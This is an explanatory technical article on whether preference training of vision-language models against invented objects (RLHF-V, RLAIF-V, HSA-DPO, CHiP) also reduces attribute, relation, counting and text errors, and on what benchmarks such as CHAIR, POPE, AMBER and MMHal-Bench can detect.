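# Does training vision-language models to invent fewer objects also reduce errors about attributes, relations, counts and text?

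## Types of visual error, and how AI feedback and benchmarks treat them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. In most of these models, a vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a connecting network translates those vectors into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The answers are fluent but often wrong. Researchers call a statement in an answer a hallucination if it contradicts the image or if nothing in the image supports it. The most studied kind is the invented object, such as a bench in the caption of a photograph with no bench.

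Since 2023, developers have trained vision-language models on judgments of their answers, first from people and then from other models, which are cheaper. This training sharply reduces the rate of invented objects on the usual tests. But models also get colours wrong, put things on the wrong side of each other, miscount and misread signs. The effect of the training on those mistakes is much less clear, partly because several of the usual tests cannot detect them.

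### Six mistakes in one caption

In a hypothetical photograph, one black dog sits to the right of a green bench. A banner above them reads CLOSED, and there is no frisbee. A model generates the description "Two brown dogs sit to the left of a red bench under a banner reading OPEN, with a frisbee."

The caption contains six errors of five types. The frisbee is an *existence error*, an object that the caption names but that is not in the image. "Brown" and "red" are *attribute errors*, which give a present object the wrong colour, material, size or state. "To the left of" is a *relation error*, which gives the wrong position or interaction between objects. "Two" is a *counting error*. "OPEN" is a *text error*, which misreads or invents writing in the image.

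An attribute error can only be about an object that is in the image. If the caption had said "a yellow frisbee", "yellow" would not count as a seventh error, because there is no frisbee. Removing an invented object also removes every statement about it, so if "yellow" did count as an error, removing the frisbee would be recorded as progress on colours.

Researchers classify errors differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats a wrong number as an attribute error. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) puts number and location at the "object level" with object type, colour, shape and posture at an attribute level, and relations at a scene level. *HALC* (2024) treats counting questions as a test of object existence, while *FGAIF* (2024) groups them with attributes. So a reported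 fall in either "attribute hallucination" or "object hallucination" may be a fall in miscounting. None of these schemes has a separate class for misread text.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct one model's answers to about 1,400 prompts, segment by segment. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0% and actions for 5.3%, and the rest were miscellaneous. Well over half of the corrections in this sample therefore involved something other than objects, though the shares will differ for other models.

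### What CHAIR counts

The standard measure of invented objects is older than the current models. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of objects not in the image}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one such object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

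(The 2018 definition of the second form speaks of sentences. Work on longer answers counts whole captions.)

The calculation first splits the caption into words and makes plurals singular. A list of synonyms then maps the words onto 80 object categories from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, so that "player" becomes "person". Words not on the list are ignored. An object counts as present if it appears in either the image's segmentation labels or its human-written reference captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because, with only one, the metric counted some objects that were in the image as hallucinations. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people leave many visible objects out of captions.

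In the dog and bench caption, the first step turns "dogs" into "dog", which discards the number before any comparison. "Brown", "red" and "left" are not counted because they don't name objects, and neither the banner nor its wording is counted because "banner" is not one of the 80 categories. That leaves dog, bench and frisbee. Only the frisbee is wrong, so CHAIRi is 1/3. If the model drops the last three words, CHAIRi falls to 0/2, a perfect score, even though the caption still contains five errors. A correct caption ("One black dog sits to the right of a green bench under a banner reading CLOSED") would get the same score.

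*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes that CHAIR cannot work without an object vocabulary, a fixed list of the names it can recognise. Many researchers also report coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the caption names. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) calls this figure recall and adds it so that a model cannot look better merely by leaving content out. Coverage does not detect the five remaining errors either, because both captions name the dog and the bench and so score two out of two.

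CHAIR scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave several models two nearly synonymous instructions, one asking for a short caption and the other for a brief description. For LLaVA, an early open model, CHAIRs rose from 32.7% with the first instruction to 62.7% with the second, while the captions grew about 40% longer. Scores can only be safely compared when the prompt and length limit stay the same. CHAIR is still in regular use, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) computes it on detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

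### How AI feedback trains a model

AI feedback means training labels produced by a model rather than a person. The labeler, the model that judges the answers, can be a stronger model, an object detector, or the model being trained.

In *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model first answers the same prompt about the same image several times, with only the random seed changed, so that the answers differ more in content than in style. A language model then splits each answer into single claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. For example, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The labeler uses the image to assign probabilities to "yes" and "no", and a claim is rejected if "no" is more likely. An answer's score is minus the number of its rejected claims. Two answers with different scores form a preference pair,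 with the higher-scoring answer marked as better. Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per prompt and discard pairs whose better answer is too short, until the better and worse answers differ in average length by less than a word. The model trains on these pairs, then generates new answers, and the process repeats.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, create pairs another way. They have one model find the faulty sentences in an answer and another rewrite them, then pair the original with the rewritten answer, which they treat as the better of the two.

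The training signal from a pair of captions depends on which errors the labeler checks for. Suppose the model writes two more captions for the photograph. Caption A is the original without the frisbee and has five errors. Caption B keeps the frisbee but gets both colours right, and has four. A labeler that catches every wrong claim scores A at −5 and B at −4, so it prefers B. A checker that only looks for a short list of objects, as in some pipelines, finds no errors in A and one in B, so it prefers A, even though A has more colour errors. The weight given to each error can also change the preference. The RLAIF-V score treats every rejected claim alike, whereas Xiao and colleagues grade errors from 1 (minor) to 3 (major) and give a wrong colour as their example of an error that should have lower priority than an invented object.

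The usual training method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. It minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and image, *y_w* is the better answer, *y_l* is the worse one, and 𝔼 is the average over all the pairs. π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer *y*. π_ref is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before training. ρ(*y*) is therefore above zero if the model being trained gives *y* a higher probability than the reference model does. The constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to that reference, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between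 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so ρ is zero for both answers and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from worse answers to better ones.

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, each conditional on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. This has a consequence for the question at hand. Let the worse answer be the original caption and the better one caption A. The two are identical up to and including "OPEN". Every term for that shared stretch appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. The loss for this pair therefore contains nothing about "two", "brown", "left", "red" or "OPEN". If the model nevertheless gets better at colours after training on pairs like this one, the improvement has to come indirectly, through parameters that the network uses for objects and colours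 alike. (Real pairs are messier, since sampled answers usually part ways early. In *RLHF-V*, where people correct an answer in place, Yu and colleagues give the tokens of corrected segments five times the weight of the rest.)

Training against invented objects could plausibly reduce some other errors indirectly, because many invented objects come from habit rather than from a misreading of pixels. Li and colleagues found that about half of the invented objects in an image belong to the ten most frequent COCO categories. *RLHF-V* found that GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of 2023, wrongly reported common living-room objects at a rate of 8.2% over all test images and 19.4% over images of living rooms. If the training weakens the general habit of writing what usually goes with a scene, other errors from that habit could fall too, such as reading a banner as OPEN because that word is common on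 shop signs. There is less reason to expect gains where habit is not the cause: a dog has no usual side of a bench, and counting chairs in a crowded room takes visual detail that the encoder may not have passed on. Rohrbach and colleagues already separated errors that a language model would predict from errors that an image classifier would make, and there is little reason to expect that reducing the first kind also reduces the second.

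### What the common benchmarks can detect

Object HalBench applies CHAIR to a fixed set of prompts, so it misses the same kinds of errors. In the version from *RLHF-V*, the model writes detailed descriptions in response to eight prompts, and a program compares the objects mentioned with COCO's labels. The response-level rate, equivalent to CHAIRs, is the share of descriptions with an invented object. The mention-level rate, equivalent to CHAIRi, is the share of object mentions that are wrong.

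Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid CHAIR's dependence on prompts and parsing. Its questions take the form "Is there a … in the image?" and require a yes or no answer, with equal numbers of present and absent objects. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or, in the "adversarial" setting, from objects that often occur together with those in the image. A common version, which *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes, uses 500 images from each of three datasets and six questions per image and setting, 27,000 in all. All the questions are about presence, and Li and colleagues expressly left number, attributes and positions to future work. POPE's F1 score combines precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right) and recall (how many of the present objects get a "yes"), and a model that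 answers "yes" to everything gets about 67. LLaVA came close to doing that in the random setting, answering "yes" to 95% of the questions, with an F1 of 68.7 and an accuracy of 54%.

AMBER consists of two tests that share 1,004 images. In the generative test, the model describes each image, and a program extracts the nouns and keeps those on a list of 337 annotated objects. The metrics are CHAIR, coverage ("Cover"), the share of descriptions with an invented object ("Hal") and the share of mentioned objects that people had marked beforehand as likely inventions ("Cog"). The list is four times as long as COCO's, but it contains only objects. Wang and colleagues say they evaluate attributes and relations only in the other test because a free description may not mention them.

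That other part asks yes/no questions: 4,924 on existence, 7,628 on attributes and 1,664 on relations. The attribute questions cover state (colour and shape, for example), number and action. The relation questions all ask whether two objects are in direct contact, so an AMBER score for relations doesn't measure errors about left and right, and neither half of the benchmark would detect the dog on the wrong side of the bench. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes the relation questions as covering spatial or semantic relationships, which is broader than what the question template tests.

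AMBER's scoring can favor models that answer "no" too often, the opposite of POPE's bias. AMBER calculates precision and recall on questions whose true answer is "no". That includes every existence question, so a model that always says "no" scores 100% on them. For attributes, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of the true answers are "no". A model that always says "no" would then get an F1 of roughly 67, higher than the 64.6 scored by LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA. Since LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 71% of all the questions, training it to say "no" more often would raise its F1 even if it didn't get better at recognizing what is in an image. Accuracy over all questions is a safer measure for attributes.

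AMBER's breakdown by type is nonetheless its most useful feature here, because it shows that performance on one type is only loosely related to performance on another. Among the 2023 models, mPLUG-Owl2 beat LLaVA-1.5 on existence (F1 of 89.1 against 83.3) but lost to it on relations (54.3 against 65.6). In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023), another model scores slightly below LLaVA-1.5 on existence (0.81 against 0.83) but above it on attributes (0.70 against 0.64). Because these models differ in many ways, the comparisons don't show what a given round of training does, but they do show that a model's performance on one type can't be inferred from its performance on another.

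*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, which uses open-ended questions, partly because yes/no results sometimes disagreed with what models wrote in a full description. It has 96 questions in eight categories: object attribute, adversarial object (a question about something absent), comparison, counting, spatial relation, environment, holistic description, and "others", which mixes text and icon recognition with faulty reasoning. These categories nominally cover all five error types, but each has only twelve questions, one per topic, so one changed answer moves a category's error rate by about eight percentage points.

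Another weakness is the judge, a text-only GPT-4 that compares each answer with a human-written answer and a list of the image's contents. Sun and colleagues report that it agreed with people in 94% of cases on two models, but they also warn that short or evasive answers can score well. *RLHF-V* found it unreliable at spotting hallucinations because the written annotations are incomplete, so Yu and colleagues had people do that part instead.

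MME is a broad test with 14 subtasks, according to *Socratic Questioning* (2025). Hallucination studies usually use four of them: existence, count, position and colour. Most of the questions need only a yes or no answer, according to *Generate, but Verify* (2025). The position subtask covers where objects are, so MME is one of the few common tests that could catch an error such as placing a dog on the wrong side. MME also tests reading text, but hallucination studies usually leave that subtask out.

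MHumanEval, also from *RLHF-V*, uses 50 prompts from Object HalBench and all 96 from MMHal-Bench. People mark the wrong segments in each answer and label them as errors about objects, positions, numbers or other things.

| Benchmark | Existence | Attribute | Relation | Counting | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench (descriptions) | 80 COCO objects | no | no | no | no |
| POPE (yes/no) | yes | no | no | no | no |
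| AMBER, generative part | 337 objects | no | no | no | no |
| AMBER, yes/no part | yes, true answer always "no" | state, action | direct contact only | yes, filed under attributes | no |
| MMHal-Bench (open questions) | 12 questions | 12, plus 12 comparisons | 12, spatial | 12 | mixed into "others" |
| MME, usual four subtasks | yes | colour | position | yes | no, separate subtask |
| MHumanEval (people mark errors) | yes | mixed into "others" | position | yes | mixed into "others" |

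Even when a benchmark scores a type of error separately, its questions can mix that type with others. *MMRel* (2024), a benchmark for relations, gives the example of asking whether a blue bird is to the right of a yellow bird. If the model gets it wrong, nobody can tell whether it confused the sides or the colours. MMRel leaves attributes out of its questions for that reason.

### What would count as transfer

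Transfer, in this context, is a fall in one type of error that comes from training aimed at another. To measure it, take for each type *k* the error rate per claim:

$$e_k = \frac{\text{wrong claims of type } k}{\text{all claims of type } k}$$

Training a model to invent fewer objects transfers to colour if the share of its colour statements that are wrong also falls. A drop in the number of colour errors is not enough, because the model may be making fewer statements about colour. Suppose a model makes 100 statements about colour over a set of images and gets 20 wrong, and after training makes 60 and gets 12 wrong. It makes eight fewer errors, but its error rate is still 20%.

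Rates per answer have the same weakness. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims contains at least one error 65% of the time, and an answer with five claims 41% of the time. A model can cut its share of faulty answers by more than a third just by making half as many claims. The share of faulty answers can also rise while individual claims become more accurate. When Wang and colleagues tested MiniGPT-v2 at two successive stages of its training, the share of its object mentions that were wrong fell from 35.0% to 32.8%, but the share of descriptions with an invented object rose from 57.6% to 67.4% because the later version named more of what was in the image.

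Even the error rate per claim can mislead, because a model might leave out the colours it is least sure of. Its remaining claims would then be more accurate even though it perceived colours no better. Fixed questions avoid this problem because the model has to answer all of them both before and after training, but they allow the drift towards "no" that inflates an AMBER score. The most convincing evidence would be a model that makes fewer colour errors per colour mentioned in free descriptions and is also more accurate on a balanced set of colour questions.

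A total score cannot replace separate scores for each type of error. More than a third of AMBER's yes/no questions concern existence and under an eighth concern relations, so the total can rise with no change in relations. The size of the improvement in *RLHF-V* also depends on the benchmark. After training, the share of answers with an invented object fell by 76% on Object HalBench. On MHumanEval, where people marked errors without being limited to a fixed list, the share with an object error fell by 35%, from 33.6% to 21.9%, and the share with any error fell by 26%, from 74.7% to 55.5%.

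Position errors also fell in that experiment, from 16.4% to 7.5% of answers, and number errors fell from 26.0% to 14.4%. The people giving feedback had corrected positions and numbers along with everything else, so the training targeted these errors directly and the drops should not be counted as transfer. Ordinary fine-tuning on a question-answering dataset, with no preference pairs, had already reduced number errors to 17.1%. The feedback accounts for the remaining 2.7-point drop in number errors, which is four answers on a test of 146 prompts.

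## RLAIF-V on object tests and on whole-response tests

*RLHF-V* used feedback from people. *RLAIF-V*, by a largely overlapping group of researchers, used feedback from open models instead and ran many of the same tests, so readers can compare its effect on invented objects with its effect on errors of all kinds.

### Which claims the labeler judged

Yu and colleagues trained two models this way. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B (7 billion parameters) on judgments from LLaVA-NeXT, a 34B open model. They trained OmniLMM, a 12B open model, on its own judgments. Training took four rounds of sampling, claim-checking and DPO, with about 4,000 prompts in each. Each round used new answers from the updated model, so the feedback covered mistakes it was still making.

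This procedure does not limit the feedback to a list of objects. A claim about a colour or the number of dogs would get its own question, like the claim about the clock. The prompts come from seven datasets, including TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the image. Given the dog and bench caption, the labeler could in principle have rejected all six errors.

As with *RLHF-V*, a fall in colour errors might therefore reflect training aimed at colours rather than transfer.

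The labeler's accuracy on each type of claim is unknown. In a sample of its pairs, people judged the preferred answer at least as good as the other 96.7% of the time, but a labeler that caught invented objects and missed wrong positions could still produce many pairs that people accept. Yu and colleagues also had the labeler grade whole answers, with one point for naming no absent objects, one for correct attributes and positions, and one for correct relations. People agreed with only 66.7% of those pairs, and training on them lowered the Object HalBench rate only from 54.5% to 53.1%. Listing the error types in the instructions was evidently not enough, and asking about one claim at a time worked far better.

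Some errors should still be hard to remove. If the model misreads a sign the same way in every sampled answer, both answers in every pair contain the false claim, so the model has no correct reading to learn from. A model that labels its own answers may also repeat the misreading when it checks them.

The score favors short answers, because it subtracts for rejected claims and adds nothing for correct ones. An answer with ten claims, one of them false, gets the same score as an answer that makes only the false claim. Yu and colleagues tested using the share of claims rejected instead of the number. With the share, 27.1% of descriptions had an invented object, against 13.3% with the number, and people found errors in 53.4% of answers, against 41.8%. They kept the number and relied on the length filter to stop the model from learning to give shorter answers, but the trained model does name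 fewer of the objects that are really there.

### Scores before and after training

The table gives error rates in percent. For AMBER, the error rate is 100 minus the accuracy. The relative reductions are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Relative fall | OmniLMM 12B | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object | 54.5 → 10.5 | 80.7% | 19.4 → 4.5 | 76.8% |
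| Object HalBench, wrong object mentions | 27.8 → 5.2 | 81.3% | 10.9 → 2.9 | 73.4% |
| MHumanEval, answers with any error | 67.1 → 44.5 | 33.7% | 52.7 → 35.6 | 32.4% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with any error | 63.5 → 32.3 | 49.1% | 36.5 → 32.3 | 11.5% |
| AMBER yes/no questions, wrong answers | 26.5 → 23.2 | 12.5% | 13.5 → 12.0 | 11.1% |

The steepest falls are on Object HalBench, the test with the narrowest scope. It uses 300 COCO images. In the version from *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues have ChatGPT list the objects in each description and instruct it to leave out properties such as colour and material. Yet four of the eight prompts explicitly ask the model being tested to describe colours and shapes, so the scoring discards statements that could contain attribute errors.

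The gap between 81% and 34% is not enough to show that the training did little to reduce the other errors. About two-thirds of MHumanEval is MMHal-Bench questions, many of which need a short answer rather than a description, and people also mark invented objects that are not on COCO's list. Both differences could keep the overall rate high even if every remaining error were about an object.

The MMHal-Bench figures depend on a text-only judge and a small number of questions. The 7B model's faulty answers fell from 61 to 31, while the 12B model's fell by only four, from 35 to 31.

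The object rate also predicts the overall error rate poorly across models. *RLAIF-V* reports that LLaVA-NeXT invented an object in 12.6% of descriptions, while HA-DPO, a 7B model trained on preference pairs built by rule, did so in 39.9%. Yet people found an error of some kind in 53.4% of each model's MHumanEval answers.

### Why the overall rate cannot establish transfer

MHumanEval's labels by error type could have shown which types of error became less common. But for RLAIF-V, people recorded only whether each answer contained an error. Yu and colleagues say this was to control the cost.

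A total like this fits very different stories. Suppose that 50% of a model's answers contain an object error and 40% contain some other error, and that the two occur independently. The share of answers with at least one error is then

$$1-(1-0.5)(1-0.4)=0.70.$$

Now let training cut object errors to 10% of answers and leave everything else alone:

$$1-(1-0.1)(1-0.4)=0.46.$$

The overall rate falls from 70% to 46%, close to the observed fall from 67.1% to 44.5%, even though errors about colours, positions and numbers do not improve. The rates in this example are invented to illustrate the problem and do not estimate what happened to LLaVA. If object errors had instead fallen to 30% and other errors to 23%, the overall rate would be almost the same, but nearly half of the other errors would be gone.

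Human labels from *RLHF-V* give weak evidence on whether a fall in object errors alone explains the 7B model's drop of 22.6 points. Yu and colleagues found object errors in 30.8% of MHumanEval answers from LLaVA 1.5 13B, the larger version of the 7B model, and errors of any kind in 61.0%. For object errors alone to explain the drop, at least 22.6% of the 7B model's original answers must have had object errors and no other errors. If the 7B model made object errors about as often as the 13B model, that would be nearly three-quarters of its answers with an object error. This seems unlikely because answers that invent objects are often long descriptions with several mistakes, so some other errors probably fell as well. The inference is loose, though, because the 7B model invents objects somewhat more often than the 13B model on Object HalBench (54.5% against 46.3%), and a different round of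 human labeling may have been stricter or more lenient.

Better evidence comes from using the DPO-trained model to score answers. The score is how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under the reference model. Yu and colleagues averaged this score over the tokens to avoid favouring short answers, and had the 12B model pick the best of 16 sampled answers. Its Object HalBench rate stayed at 4.5%, but the human-judged error rate fell from 35.6% to 29.5%, or from 52 faulty answers to 43, and the MMHal-Bench rate fell from 32.3% to 26.0%. The object test did not detect most of the errors this selection removed. Some of those errors may still have been invented objects that are not on COCO's list, so the fall cannot be attributed to fewer errors about colours or positions.

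### Object rates against AMBER accuracy

Yu and colleagues ran several variants of the training on LLaVA 1.5 7B and scored them on both Object HalBench and AMBER's yes/no questions. Comparing the runs shows how closely the two scores track each other.

| Training of LLaVA 1.5 7B | Descriptions with an invented object (%) | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
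| Feedback from GPT-4V | 37.9 | 72.8 | 82.6 |
| RLAIF-V, OmniLMM 12B as labeler | 33.0 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| Human corrections from *RLHF-V* | 28.5 | 76.4 | 84.6 |
| As the next row, but human-written better answers | 25.7 | 73.3 | 83.0 |
| RLAIF-V on the *RLHF-V* prompts | 10.1 | 80.1 | 86.1 |
| Full RLAIF-V, four rounds | 10.5 | 76.8 | 84.5 |

The run with human-written better answers halved the rate of invented objects but ended slightly below the untrained model in accuracy. Training on GPT-4V's feedback had a similar result. The last two rows have nearly the same object rate but differ by 3.3 points in accuracy, as much as the full training gained over no training. POVID has the highest AMBER accuracy of the 7B models compared, 82.9%, but it invents an object in 48.1% of descriptions, and people found errors in 67.8% of its answers.

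Even full RLAIF-V's gain could come from objects alone. Existence questions make up 34.6% of this part of AMBER. If accuracy on them rose by about 9.5 points, total accuracy would rise by the observed 3.3 points even with no net change on attributes and relations.

The F1 column suggests something less welcome. Let *e* be the share of all questions that the model gets wrong and *t* the share to which it correctly answers "no", the answer on which AMBER bases its F1. Then

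$$F_1=\frac{2t}{2t+e},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{e\,F_1}{2(1-F_1)}.$$

For the untrained 7B model, *e* is 0.265 and F1 is 0.777, so *t* is about 0.46. Subtracting that from the accuracy of 73.5% leaves correct "yes" answers on about 27% of all questions. After full RLAIF-V, *t* is about 0.63 and correct "yes" answers fall to about 14%, roughly half the earlier share. No existence question has "yes" as its true answer, so the lost correct "yes" answers were all about an attribute, a number, an action or a contact between objects. In the run with human-written better answers, correct "yes" answers fell to about 8%.

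This reconstruction uses rounded totals and assumes that both scores cover the same questions and that every reply counts as "yes" or "no". It shows that much of the rise in F1 came from the 7B model answering "no" more often rather than from better judgment. It does not show that accuracy on attributes fell, because a model that says "no" more often also rejects more false statements about them. The 12B model barely shifted towards "no", with its correct "yes" answers going from about 29% of all questions to 28%. Its 1.5-point gain in accuracy is smaller than the 7B model's but easier to attribute to better judgment.

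### RefoMB and its question categories

Yu and colleagues write that common object hallucination is "mostly eliminated", which they give as one reason for building a new benchmark, RefoMB. It has 120 images with three instructions each. GPT-4 compares a model's answer with GPT-4V's answer to the same instruction, and the answer with fewer hallucinations wins on trustworthiness. GPT-4 relies on a written description of the image, not the image itself. These descriptions average 706 words, and GPT-4V drafted them before people corrected and extended them over several rounds. In a sample of 100 comparisons, a human annotator agreed with 96 of GPT-4's verdicts, compared with 85 for MMHal-Bench.

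Counting hallucinations favours answers that make fewer claims, and GPT-4V's answers make many. In one published example, the question is about the main colours in a picture of a room before and after renovation. The 12B model's answer mentions whites, beiges and "pops of color" from the artwork. GPT-4V's answer lists blues, greens, yellows, purple, grays and a gold mirror, and assigns most of them to particular objects. Each added colour could be wrong, so a higher win rate over GPT-4V does not necessarily mean better perception of colour.

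RefoMB provides results by question category. The figures below are trustworthiness win rates against GPT-4V on the larger of its two splits, before and after training. A score of 50 would match GPT-4V.

| Question category (number of questions) | LLaVA 1.5 7B | OmniLMM 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception (61) | 50.0 → 59.8 | 54.1 → 65.6 |
| Relation reasoning (38) | 36.8 → 39.5 | 35.5 → 56.6 |
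| Attribute reasoning (32) | 42.2 → 35.9 | 48.4 → 55.7 |
| All eight categories (261) | 36.8 → 44.4 | 45.4 → 54.8 |

The 7B model's gain was uneven across categories. It won about six more questions on fine-grained perception, one more on relations and two fewer on attributes. Text-reading results changed by at most one question in either model. With so few questions, the drop on attributes is weak evidence of a decline, and on the smaller split, which has 12 attribute questions, the win rate rose from 29.2% to 38.5%. The 12B model's gain on relations is stronger evidence of a real change. It won eight more of the 38 questions, and its win rate on the smaller split's 14 relation questions also rose, from 33.3% to 57.1%.

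However, the scores are grouped by type of question rather than type of error, and any hallucination in an answer can lose the comparison, whatever the question was about. If the 12B model stopped inventing bystanders when asked how the people in a photograph are related, its score on relations would rise even if it made no fewer errors about relations. The categories also differ from the error types they resemble. "Attribute reasoning" covers inferences about such things as an object's function or a person's identity, while colour, material and shape come under fine-grained perception, together with the objects themselves. "How many people are in the picture?" is classed as logical reasoning.

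MMHal-Bench's categories are closer to error types. Yu and colleagues use them to compare where models go wrong, but they report category scores for LLaVA 1.5 and OmniLMM only before training. Across the eight categories, LLaVA 1.5's scores correlate at 0.81 with OmniLMM's and at −0.09 with those of Muffin, the model that *RLHF-V* started from. Muffin wrote 38.7% of the answers in the *RLHF-V* dataset, and LLaVA 1.5 7B wrote none. Yu and colleagues think this mismatch is why the human corrections helped LLaVA 1.5 less than feedback on its own answers did. Eight scores, each from a dozen questions, are weak evidence for a correlation, but the explanation fits the idea that preference training mainly suppresses the mistakes that appear in its pairs.

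### A similar gap after training on human corrections

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, found an even wider gap between the object test and MMHal-Bench. They trained on about 5,000 pairs of human corrections from the *RLHF-V* dataset rather than AI feedback. CHiP extends ordinary DPO by giving extra weight to the corrected segments and scoring answers token by token as well as whole. It also trains on pairs of images, so that the model learns to assign the correct answer a higher probability with the real image than with a noisy copy.

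On LLaVA-1.6 7B, a later LLaVA model, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 14.1% to 11.0% with DPO and to 4.9% with CHiP. The MMHal-Bench error rate went from 42.7% to 43.8% with DPO and to 39.6% with CHiP. CHiP therefore removed 65% of the descriptions with invented objects and 7% of the MMHal-Bench errors, which is three answers out of 96. The gap was narrower with Muffin as the starting model, where CHiP cut the invented-object rate from 21.5% to 6.2% and the MMHal-Bench rate from 60.4% to 49.0%. Muffin's own answers also make up the largest part of the training data, which agrees with the explanation in *RLAIF-V*.

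Fu and colleagues did not trust GPT-4's verdicts on MMHal-Bench, so they had experts compare the DPO and CHiP versions of LLaVA-1.6 directly. The experts rated the two equal on 63.5% of the questions and preferred CHiP on 24%, which leaves about 12% for DPO. CHiP therefore won on about 11 more of the 96 questions than DPO did, but the two tied on most questions even though the DPO version invented objects in more than twice as many descriptions.

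## HSA-DPO scored by error type

Xiao and colleagues, whose find-and-rewrite method also uses AI feedback, published the breakdown by error type that is missing for RLAIF-V. They trained LLaVA-1.5 13B with hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO) and compared its scores on each of AMBER's question types with those of the original model. Scores improved on every type, with the largest gains on existence and number and only small gains on relation and action.

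### Labels, detector and rewriter

Xiao and colleagues first collected 6,000 answers about images from Visual Genome, a dataset with short written descriptions of many regions in each image. Of these, 5,000 were detailed descriptions and 1,000 were replies to questions that call for some reasoning. GPT-4 checked the detailed descriptions and GPT-4V checked the replies. Both models tagged faulty sentences as containing an object, attribute or relationship error, explained each fault, and rated its severity from 1 to 3.

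GPT-4 had no access to the images. It compared each description with the region annotations, which give a phrase, position and size for every region, so it was unlikely to catch a wrong colour unless an annotator had mentioned the colour. It also had instructions to tag an error only when it was very confident. It had no tag for miscounting or misread text, so it had to give those errors another tag or ignore them.

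Xiao and colleagues trained InternVL-Chat-Plus, an open model with about 40B parameters, to reproduce GPT-4's labels so that they wouldn't have to pay for GPT-4 on every answer. This detector checked more answers sentence by sentence, and LLaVA-1.6 34B used its findings to rewrite the faulty answers. The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 8,000 pairs of original and rewritten answers.

When LLaVA-1.6 rewrote answers without the detector's findings, the trained model invented an object in 42.1% of its Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 5.3% when LLaVA-1.6 had them. LLaVA-1.6 is evidently bad at finding errors by itself, so any error the detector misses will probably stay in the preferred answer.

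Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on 150 segments of text that people had labelled. They report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Error in the segment | Segments | Detector gave the right tag | GPT-4V gave the right tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 40 | 37 | 19 |
| Attribute | 22 | 7 | 12 |
| Relationship | 19 | 9 | 15 |

The detector flagged 72 of the 81 faulty segments as faulty. At least 32 of the 41 attribute and relationship errors therefore got some tag, but only 16 got the right one. A wrong tag need not spoil the rewrite, since the detector also explains each fault. It does mean that the detector's tags are a poor guide to how many errors of each type the training pairs contain. (GPT-4V did better on attributes and relationships, but it flagged nearly everything, including 54 of the 69 correct segments.)

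### Severity in the loss

HSA-DPO changes the DPO loss in one place. Let $s_j$ be the severity of sentence $j$ in the worse answer, with 0 for a sentence without errors, and let $T$ be the number of sentences. The severity of the whole answer is the average

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}s_j,$$

and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-S\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)\right].$$

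If S is 1, this is ordinary DPO.

The severity scale ranks errors by how much they distort a reader's picture of the scene. In the example that Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4, chairs of the wrong colour score 1, a racket in the wrong hand scores 2, and a tennis court that isn't there scores 3. A five-sentence description whose only error is the colour of the chairs has a severity score S of 0.2, while one whose only error is the tennis court has an S of 0.6. At the start of training, the gradient that lowers the probability of the worse answer is proportional to S, so it is three times as large for the invented court as for the wrong colour. The gradient that raises the probability of the better answer is the same in both cases. The loss therefore gives most attribute errors less weight than most invented objects.

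However, the multiplier applies to the whole answer, so a wrong colour gets the same weight as an invented object in the same description.

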